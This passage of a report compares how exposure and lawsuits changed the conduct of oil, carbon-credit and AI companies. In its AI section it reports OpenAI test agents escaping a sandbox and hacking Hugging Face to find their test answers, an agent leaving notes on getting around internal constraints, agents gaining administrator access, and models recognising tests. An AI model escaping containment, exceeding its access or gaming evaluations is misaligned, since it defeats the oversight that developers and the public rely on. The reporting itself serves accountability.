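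The investors withdrew the resolution within two weeks, but Exxon continued its lawsuit because they could have filed the resolution again the next year. In May the judge dismissed the case against Follow This because the Texas court had no jurisdiction over it, but let the case against Arjuna continue. Arjuna then promised not to file any more resolutions about Exxon's emissions. That left nothing to decide, so the judge dismissed the rest of the case in June.

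Exxon never won a ruling that it could exclude the resolution, but the promise it got was broader than such a ruling would have been. The investors' early withdrawal suggests that they backed down mainly because of the prospect of a lawsuit. CalPERS, California's big public pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors in protest, but other shareholders re-elected them.

### Exxon and the plastics dispute

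Exxon filed its next suit in response to a greenwashing case that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, brought against it in September 2024. Bonta alleged that the company had deceived the public about plastic recycling for half a century. Part of the dispute concerns "advanced recycling", which uses heat to break plastic down into raw materials. Bonta alleged that 92 percent of the plastic waste Exxon processed this way did not become new plastic.

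In January 2025 Exxon sued Bonta, the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups for defamation in a federal court in Texas. Exxon accused them of conspiring to make damaging statements about its plastics recycling technology, according to Fortune (2025). The company says the technology works and has committed $200 million to expanding it. If Bonta's statements were false and lost Exxon customers, defamation law is the normal remedy. The Sierra Club called the suit "a shameless attempt at intimidation", according to Floodlight's *ExxonMobil sues, doubling down on advanced plastics recycling*.

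In February 2026 Judge Michael Truncale dismissed the environmental groups from Exxon's defamation suit because his court had no jurisdiction over them. They had been defendants for 13 months, and he did not consider whether they had said anything false. He let the case against Bonta continue. Bonta had argued that officials are immune when they speak as part of their job, but one of the statements was in a campaign email to people in Texas, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *California AG Bonta Appeals Ruling in Exxon Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Bonta appealed within days.

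The suit looks least like a SLAPP in its claims against Bonta, because a state attorney general has government lawyers and is hard to silence with legal fees. The environmental groups were more vulnerable. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but Exxon sued in federal court, where the law does not apply under a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers the state.

The suit has not stopped the groups' own case. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let them continue with a claim that Exxon's plastics are a public nuisance, according to Bloomberg Law.

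A company can also burden critics without suing them. Sanders (2026), in *Exxon targets scientists with subpoenas in response to a plastics lawsuit*, reports that Exxon has demanded years of records from scientists who are not involved in the case. The article appeared on a news site linked to the Center for Climate Integrity, a group that campaigns against oil companies. A defendant is entitled to look for evidence, and Boulder's lawyers hope to use the same power against ExxonMobil. But university scientists have far less help searching for records than an oil company does, and anti-SLAPP laws generally offer them little protection because nobody has sued them. Some critics of AI companies have received subpoenas too.

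## Whether exposure changed what companies do or only what they say

Exposure has often changed what companies advertise, and sometimes the rules for measuring what they claim. There is much less evidence that exposure reduced pollution, and most of that evidence comes from places where an authority could force a company to act. A company can also respond by suing its critics or no longer talking about its environmental record, without changing how it affects the environment.

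### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Journalists and campaigners tend to choose large, well-known companies that make bold claims, and such companies also get more attention from investors and regulators. If an exposed company later cuts its emissions more than an obscure one, the exposure may not be the reason.

Chance can also make exposure look effective. Suppose a gas site vents heavily on one day in ten, and a satellite passes over on one of those days. The next pass will probably find no heavy venting even if the operator ignored the alert, so comparing the two images could suggest an improvement when the operator has changed nothing.

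Other pressures changed at the same time. *Net Zero Claims Under the Gun*, by the law firm Katten, attributes the disappearance of net-zero claims from American advertising to doubts about offsets, lawsuits and the backlash against ESG. These all arrived within a few years of each other, so a single company's history can't separate their effects.

A comparison group helps show how much of a change is due to exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that exposed companies cut their emissions by 10 percent over three years, while similar companies that were not exposed cut theirs by 8 percent. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, exposure accounts for about 2 percentage points of the cut.

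Economists have used the 2023 carbon credit scandals for comparisons of this kind because the scandals hit many buyers at a time none of them had chosen. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) uses records of nearly all voluntary offsetting, linked to the buyers, to study how access to offsets affects companies' incentives to cut their own emissions. But the buyers still decided whether to stop offsetting, and a company that already had a plan to cut its emissions could stop more easily.

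Another study, *Do investors care about the rainforest?*, covers 781 listed companies and 3,072 announcements that they had used credits. It is an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement. This method can show whether investors valued offsetting less after the Guardian's investigation, but not whether the companies emitted less.

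### The fall of the carbon market

Trading in voluntary carbon credits has fallen to about a quarter of the $2 billion it was worth in 2022, according to the University of Cambridge. The market lost more than $1.1 billion of its value in 2023, which Swinfield and colleagues attribute partly to the controversy over forest credits. It fell another 29 percent in 2024, to $535 million, according to the commodities site Czapp.

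The investigation probably contributed to the market's decline. At the end of 2022, rainforest credits sold for between $3.05 and $6.80. In the week ending 23 January 2023, just after the story appeared, Czapp reported prices between $2.25 and $5.00, about a quarter lower at both ends. But the market had already begun to shrink in 2022, since Tran, in *Meeting the Moment, Making the Market*, counts 2024 as the third year in a row in which its value fell.

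Companies also kept using credits, so the collapse was mostly in trading. The trading figures count every sale, and a credit can be sold several times before a company uses it to offset emissions. Forest Trends' *Benchmark Report Finds the Voluntary Carbon Market in Transition* (2025) puts use at 182 million tonnes in 2024 and at about that level since 2021. Stone's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* cites a count by Sylvera, a firm that rates credits, in which use fell by only 4.5 percent in 2025, to 168 million.

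Buyers did become choosier. In 2024, carbon credits for emissions cuts made in the previous five years cost 217 percent more than older ones, up from 53 percent more in 2023. Some buyers switched from forest projects to renewable energy projects, which the journalists had not examined, so the switch may have helped the buyers' reputations more than the climate.

### Verra's replacement method

In November 2023, ten months after the investigation, Verra released VM0048, a new method for forest projects. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by Calyx Global, another credit-rating firm, describes the method as Verra's response to the journalism and research of 2023.

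Developers used to choose their own reference areas. Under VM0048, independent data providers forecast how much forest a whole country or state will lose, map where the risk is highest and give each project a share of the total. If they expect a state to lose 10,000 hectares a year and the map places 2 percent of the risk inside one project, that project's baseline is 200 hectares a year, however threatened the developer says the forest is. Developers also can't collectively claim to have saved more forest than the state was expected to lose.

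Calyx Global's preliminary analysis of 15 established projects in Brazil suggests that they could issue about 40 percent fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50 percent or more, and a few could gain slightly. A 40 percent cut may not be enough, because the typical project in Swinfield and colleagues' study had claimed about four times as many credits as it should have and would still claim about 2.4 times as many after the cut.

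The new method did better in Colombia. *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, Pankhurst's 2025 master's thesis at Bangor University, applied it retrospectively to projects that researchers had already evaluated. The new baselines were on average 80 percent more conservative than the old ones, and the resulting estimates of avoided deforestation were close to the independent estimates. Both analyses estimate what the method would do, since Verra had not yet issued any credits under it.

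VM0048 still forecasts deforestation from past losses. Where losses have been falling, as in parts of the Amazon, an average of past years will set the baseline too high. Swinfield and colleagues note that actual losses in regions without projects have differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. They favor issuing credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest. Developers still choose the figure for how much carbon their forest holds, and they monitor its losses themselves.

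The change has been slow. In April 2026, two and a half years after the release, the first credits were only "on the verge" of being issued. The 97 existing projects must adopt the method at their next verification, once the map for their region has been available for six months. As of April 2026, only Peru and five Brazilian states had final maps.

Some developers avoided the new maps by requesting verification before the deadline. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification, only three were going to use the maps. In the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia, probably none of the four projects would. Calyx Global says some projects could not wait for the maps and others chose not to, so skipping them isn't always evidence that a developer wanted to keep an inflated baseline.

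### What the forest projects lost

The fall in demand also hurt projects that had protected forest, as most of the 44 projects in Swinfield and colleagues' study had. The damage is hard to estimate because the $1.1 billion lost in 2023 covers every kind of voluntary credit, and part of that money would have gone to traders reselling credits, not to forest projects.

Honest accounting at first makes it harder for projects to cover their costs. Suppose a project spends $20,000 a year and actually prevents 1,000 tonnes of emissions. If it issues 4,000 credits, it can cover its costs at $5 each, but if it issues the correct 1,000, it needs $20 each. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that prices will have to rise, but the scandal initially pushed them down.

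A buyer who read only that most credits were worthless could not tell which projects deserved more money. Julia Jones, who co-wrote the study, says the scandal left many people thinking that paying for forest conservation through carbon finance is "a bit dodgy". The damage would probably have been smaller if the journalists had been able to give reliable results for each project.

### What the buyers did next

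Around 2020, companies were calling trainers, tea, beer and flights carbon neutral, and Shell had begun offering carbon-neutral shipments of liquefied natural gas. Trellis's *How low quality carbon credits killed sustainability buzzword carbon neutral* links the decline of such claims to doubts about the offsets behind them.

A company that drops the label may have started to cut its own emissions or may have just stopped paying for offsets, and its advertising looks the same either way. Total use of credits hardly fell, so some companies are probably still offsetting without mentioning it, which is a form of greenhushing.

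The scandal may also have made some companies do less. Jessop and Twidale of Reuters reported that the stalled offset market might lead companies to weaken or abandon their climate targets, because some had counted on credits to meet them. A target that a company could meet only with worthless credits had little value, but a company that abandons it may also abandon the real emissions cuts in its plan.

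Defenders of offsetting argue that buyers of credits cut their own emissions "further and faster" than other companies. In *Offsets discredited*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Cabello accuses two industry-backed reports of using data selected to support this claim. Even if the pattern is real, it would not show that buying credits helped companies cut emissions, because companies that care about the climate may be more likely to do both.

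Kim, Li and Wu (2026) have better evidence on how scrutiny affects buyers. They studied how companies responded to ESG rating downgrades they had not caused. Companies whose own emissions would have been expensive to cut used more offsets instead. Those that faced little outside scrutiny of their climate claims, or had weak internal climate oversight, used more cheap, low-quality credits.

This suggests that companies buy better credits when they expect someone to check. But companies under close scrutiny may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, and a company can buy better credits without emitting less.

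### Whether anyone answers a methane alert

Methane alerts offer a more direct test, because a repair changes how much gas escapes. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Methane Alert and Response System uses satellite data to notify governments and companies of large leaks. In 2024, just over 1 percent of its more than 1,200 alerts had received a substantive response, according to UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen*. In 2025, about 12 percent did, according to the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports 13 percent in July 2026, with only ten countries having reached UNEP's 2030 global goal of an 80 percent response rate.

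These figures count responses rather than repairs. To respond, a government or company has to investigate the cause and tell UNEP what it found, including whether the operator has taken any action. New Energy World notes that a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean indifference, since some countries lack the technical capacity to investigate.

UNEP had documented 25 cases of mitigation by October 2025, after more than 3,500 alerts, Argus Media reported. One leak can trigger many alerts, so the share of leaks that operators dealt with is higher than the ratio of cases to alerts. By November 2026 the total was 46 large sources in 13 countries, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026).

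UNEP compares the benefit of all 46 cases to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. The five most recent eliminated about 125,000 tonnes of methane, which UNEP equates to almost 2.5 million cars. At the same ratio of methane to cars, all 46 would come to roughly 1.3 million tonnes, or about 1 percent of what the world's fossil fuel operations release in a year. Some operators might have found their leaks without an alert, but these cases are still among the clearest signs that outside measurement changed what companies physically did.

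Exposure has not visibly reduced global methane emissions from fossil fuels. IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) estimates these emissions at 124 million tonnes a year and finds no sign of a fall in 2025. Oil and gas producers have cut their methane intensity by about 10 percent since 2019, but higher output offset the reduction. The IEA also estimates that companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes a year at no net cost, because the gas they saved would pay for the work. If so, many companies are leaving leaks unrepaired that would pay to fix, and knowing about a leak is often not enough to get it repaired.

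The US figures suggest that response rates depend on who receives the alert. The campaign group Earthworks, citing UNEP, puts the US response rate to UN alerts at 2 percent. Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies operating large leaking sites in 13 states and heard back from about half, according to *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026). Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, said that states differ in how strongly they reward or punish companies over leaks, and that many lack staff.

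More companies have also agreed to measure their methane emissions. A UNEP reporting partnership now has 164 member companies, which produce about 43 percent of the world's oil and gas. Companies with about a third of world production are on course to meet its "gold standard", which requires real measurements. Argus Media reports that UNEP still found a substantial gap between the emissions members reported and those observed in scientific studies. Some of the gap may exist because members really do emit less, since an unusually large share of their sites are offshore, where leaks are smaller.

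### New Mexico and Texas

The Delaware Basin, part of the Permian, spans the border between New Mexico and Texas. MethaneSAT found that methane intensity on the New Mexico side was less than half that on the Texas side, and attributed the difference to New Mexico's stricter rules.

This comparison is better than most because the two sides have similar geology and the same satellite observed both during the same period. A faulty instrument or a change in the price of gas is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap.

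MethaneSAT has no measurements from before the rules, which weakens this evidence. In an invented example where New Mexico's intensity is now 2 percent and Texas's is 4 percent, the rules could account for the whole gap if both states were once at 4 percent, but they made only a small difference if New Mexico was already at 2.5 percent because its wells were newer. MethaneSAT lists the age and upkeep of equipment and the capacity of pipelines among the reasons that intensity varies between regions.

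The comparison also tests regulation more than exposure, because satellites could detect leaks in both states but only New Mexico had strong rules. The gaps in New Mexico operators' reports suggest that rules may reduce leaks without making companies' figures reliable.

### Weaker rules, better satellites

Governments began to relax their methane rules just as outsiders became better at finding leaks. According to Earthworks, the EPA stopped enforcing its oil and gas methane rules in March 2025. In October 2026 President Trump announced that he was ending the Biden administration's regulations, and said this would save consumers and energy producers $45 billion. Colman and colleagues report that a few days earlier a satellite had found a large methane plume near the site of his announcement.

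In the same month, the European Commission proposed a one-year delay to rules requiring oil and gas companies to monitor and report their methane emissions. It also proposed letting member states suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay. Supporters of both rollbacks cited the cost and supply of energy during the crisis caused by the war in Iran. Opponents replied that companies can sell the gas they keep from leaking.

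The delays may also weaken the market for certified gas. Antoine Halff, who co-founded the methane-tracking firm Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that the push for certification "seems to be fading a bit". Producers have less reason to pay for a good grade if European buyers don't need one.

If satellites keep sending alerts to American operators after the federal rules are gone, researchers may be able to see how much effect the alerts have on their own, although they will have to do this without MethaneSAT.

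### Results by case

Companies changed their physical conduct mainly where someone could force them to, as with Volkswagen. In the table, "no evidence" means that no reliable evidence links the exposure or campaign to an improvement.

| Case | What kind of change followed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Measurement rules and physical conduct | The EPA added screening for defeat devices; owners could sell their cars back or have them repaired |
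| Methane leaks | Physical conduct, on a small scale | Operators dealt with 46 large sources after UN alerts, but global emissions did not fall |
| Rainforest credits | Wording and measurement rules | Companies dropped "carbon neutral" claims; Verra replaced its method; the effect on buyers' own emissions is unsettled |
| Higg Index | Wording | The coalition withdrew its labels for shoppers, but companies kept using the index among themselves |
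| DWS | Wording | DWS dropped the "ESG integrated" label |
| TotalEnergies | Wording | The company removed the last misleading message and kept its oil and gas plans |
| Shell | No evidence | Shell weakened its 2030 target and dropped its 2035 target despite the resolutions and lawsuits |
| Exxon's internal documents | No evidence | The documents supported lawsuits, most of which are unresolved |

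## Which of these routes already reach AI companies' safety claims

Regulators, employees and campaign groups are now using several of the same methods on AI companies. They have made the most progress with claims about a company's own conduct, such as whether it monitored its tests or published an assessment it had promised. Emails, contracts and logs can contradict such claims, as they did at DWS. These records are much less useful for checking whether a model is safe.

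### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, in a "sandbox" meant to keep them off the open internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

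Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had sued Exxon over plastic recycling, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He says the company tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

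No court has ruled on any of this, but the breach is not in dispute, since OpenAI itself announced it on 21 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. That gap looks bad, though the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident.

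The dispute is over whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. One breach doesn't prove that they were, because a company can monitor its tests carefully and still miss something. Proof that staff saw warnings and carried on would make a much stronger case. Press reports had already provided some leads. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which a group of state attorneys general sent in August, quotes reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices had also told reporters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests.

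OpenAI answers that Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is a weak defence against the charge of misleading people, since other labs' problems don't make OpenAI's assurances true. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. He announced a subpoena on 1 October and sued less than seven weeks later, so OpenAI may argue that he gave it little time.

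Bonta has an advantage over many critics of AI companies because Hugging Face has its own evidence of the attack. If agents escape from a sandbox but stay inside the company's network, nobody outside will see them. Bonta says OpenAI's agents have done this too, and that they obtained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems. Outsiders usually learn of such cases only if the company discloses them, an insider talks or an authority demands the records.

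The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a judge counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has named two OpenAI entities. Together they would owe $400,000 if the judge counted 80 incidents as violations, or $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled Californians. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and abate what he calls a public nuisance. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the Paris court changed only what TotalEnergies told its customers.

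California also has a law written for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. But state officials said the breach had not triggered it, according to Mission Local. The act targets catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The general law on unfair business practices has no such threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

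### Arizona's lawsuit over ChatGPT

Outsiders can talk to ChatGPT even though they can't inspect OpenAI's sandboxes. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI over the chatbot (press release, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Seven other states filed similar suits under their consumer protection laws (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, friends or the authorities.

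OpenAI says the version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce their exposure to harmful content. An investigator could test the chatbot by opening an account as a teenager and saving the conversations. A few harmful responses would disprove a promise that ChatGPT never produces such content, but OpenAI promises only to reduce exposure. Checking that requires knowing how often teenagers see harmful content, and OpenAI has those records.

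The company also says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That figure could be correct even if the users the states are worried about spend hours on it. If 95 teenagers in 100 spent five minutes a day and the other five spent three hours, the average would still be less than 14 minutes.

These suits could make companies change their products as well as their advertising. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

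### Exit agreements and dismissals

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity had made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

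OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but it made his explanation harder to accept. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. Few of the environmental exposures changed conduct so quickly. The evidence was a contract, so nobody had to interpret a measurement, and OpenAI could fix the problem by writing to its former staff.

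The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 is much harder to judge. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a letter accusing the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after finding they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called its investigation thorough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

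Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

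Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders would have to compare the messages with the policy, and even that might not settle the question, just as the internal emails at DWS did not settle why the company had dismissed Desiree Fixler. The three researchers also fear that the dismissals will discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the public may lose a source of evidence whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

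### Whistleblower law for AI companies

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

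SB 53 leaves out many people who might have relevant information. An engineer who maintains the sandboxes but isn't responsible for assessing risk may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists, so the act would probably not protect an employee for telling METR something, even if it was true and important. It also offers no reward comparable to the SEC's.

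European law covers more people. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and they can report to an authority without telling the company first. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If the company then punishes them, it has to show that it had another reason. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, so an employee who thinks a lawful experiment is reckless may have no protection.

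### Comparing promises with releases

Campaign groups can check some safety claims without insiders, because AI companies publish both their safety rules and reports on their new models. SB 53 has made these checks more useful by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by prohibiting materially misleading statements about their compliance.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tested the new law in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. As described by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, its argument had three steps:

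1. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a "high" cybersecurity risk.
2. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had explained its reading only in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

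The first two steps relied on OpenAI's own documents, and anyone could check them. In its reply, OpenAI shifted the argument to how autonomous the model was, which is much harder to settle. OpenAI said it had no definitive test and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it.

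In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. OpenAI had published a new framework in May with risk tiers from one to three for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group looked for these tiers in the reports on OpenAI's next major models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found none. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

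Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from those reports, but OpenAI's staff could have assigned tiers without publishing them there. Even if they didn't, that may not breach OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and sets none for manipulation. The omission matters most for loss of control, because the older framework doesn't assess that risk at all, according to the Midas Project. The new framework does include tiers for it, but describes most of them as "exploratory".

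AI companies write their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the commitments vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, scored these frameworks and found that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score only 54 percent. The median score in each of the study's four areas was between 16 and 21 percent. Some commitments had also become weaker over time without a clear justification. The scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises.

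Other critics compare OpenAI's conduct with its 2025 agreement with Bonta, which let it restructure as a for-profit company under the control of a non-profit foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met the agreement's minimum requirement for the foundation's board by adding a director who was not on the for-profit company's board. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors then met that description, and the *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had not met the agreement's intent. Readers can check the number of directors, but whether it satisfies the intent is a matter of opinion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, cites the Hugging Face breach as a sign that the foundation may not be supervising the company independently enough.

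Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February his office would not say whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. A watchdog can therefore publish a sound comparison and see nothing happen. Environmental groups in Canada are in the same position now that they have lost the right to bring their own cases.

### What Anthropic's listing opens up

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market. It must now file regular reports with the SEC and describe material risks to its business. Investors who bought shares under the registration statement can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For claims made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, they must normally show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the claim lost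 them money. A false safety claim that never affects the share price would therefore be hard to challenge this way.

An older case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, suggests how such a suit might work. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit go ahead in 2021, partly because a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million. Investors could use the same argument against an AI company that warned its models might escape control without disclosing that some already had.

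Shareholders have already proposed resolutions on AI at other companies. In 2023 Arjuna Capital, one of the two investors Exxon sued, asked Microsoft to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI, and about 21 percent of votes supported it. In 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted, and 37.5 percent of votes supported it. Both resolutions failed, though they asked only for disclosure and not for a particular safety measure. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' special shares carry so many votes that outside investors have little chance of passing a resolution the founders oppose.

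Anthropic's new shareholders may never be able to file a resolution. The current SEC rule that lets shareholders file resolutions requires even an investor with $25,000 of shares to hold them for a year first, so somebody who bought at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then. Replacing directors, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon, would also be difficult. Before the listing, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to choose most of Anthropic's board, and other shareholders can't take control while it keeps that right.

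Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that balance only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. ClientEarth's 27 Shell shares would not have met that threshold. The law also protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve, so a judge would probably be as reluctant to second-guess Anthropic's board as the English court was to second-guess Shell's.

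The listing may help Anthropic's employees more. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed American companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. An employee who believed a safety claim in an SEC filing was false could rely on this protection even if they didn't work in risk assessment. OpenAI's employees don't have this protection while the company stays private.

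### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. It did this during a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was behind them. It was reasonable to ask this about Encode, one of the groups, because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's position.

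The demands went well beyond funding. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting in the state legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring. In June 2025, the Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project (2025) had published a critical report on the restructuring. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded their groups. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

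Like a SLAPP, such a demand costs a small group legal fees even if the group has nothing to hide. Former employees may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if OpenAI could later obtain their messages. The Midas Project still made both of its SB 53 accusations the year after the subpoenas. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

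## What cannot yet be measured from outside about AI safety

The Midas Project could check whether OpenAI had published what it promised, but not whether OpenAI's models were safe. Outsiders can measure methane emissions by satellite, but they have no comparable instrument for AI safety. They can still measure a few things relevant to safety, and auditors with access to a company's records could check many more.

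### Comparing AI with methane

Satellites can expose a methane leak because the gas drifts off the company's property, where anyone may look for it without permission. Analysts also agree on a unit, kilograms an hour, and agree that less is better. A leaking valve behaves the same whether or not a satellite is overhead, unlike Volkswagen's diesels, whose software could detect a test. The table applies these four conditions to AI.

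| What an outsider might measure | Leaves a trace outside the company? | Agreed unit? | Possible without permission? | Unable to adapt to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane from a gas site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A released model's outputs | Yes | Partly: many benchmarks, but no accepted score for safety | Mostly: anyone can open an account, but the company can close it | No: models can recognise some tests |
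| Incidents that hit third parties | Yes, if the victim notices | No: companies count incidents differently | Yes | Yes: there is no test to recognise |
| Computing capacity seen from satellites | Yes | Partly: power capacity in megawatts | Yes | Mostly: a big data centre is hard to hide |
| Safeguards during internal training and testing | Rarely | No | No | No: staff can prepare for a visit |
| A model's tendency to act harmfully in untested conditions | Not until it does so | No | No, and access may not be enough | No |

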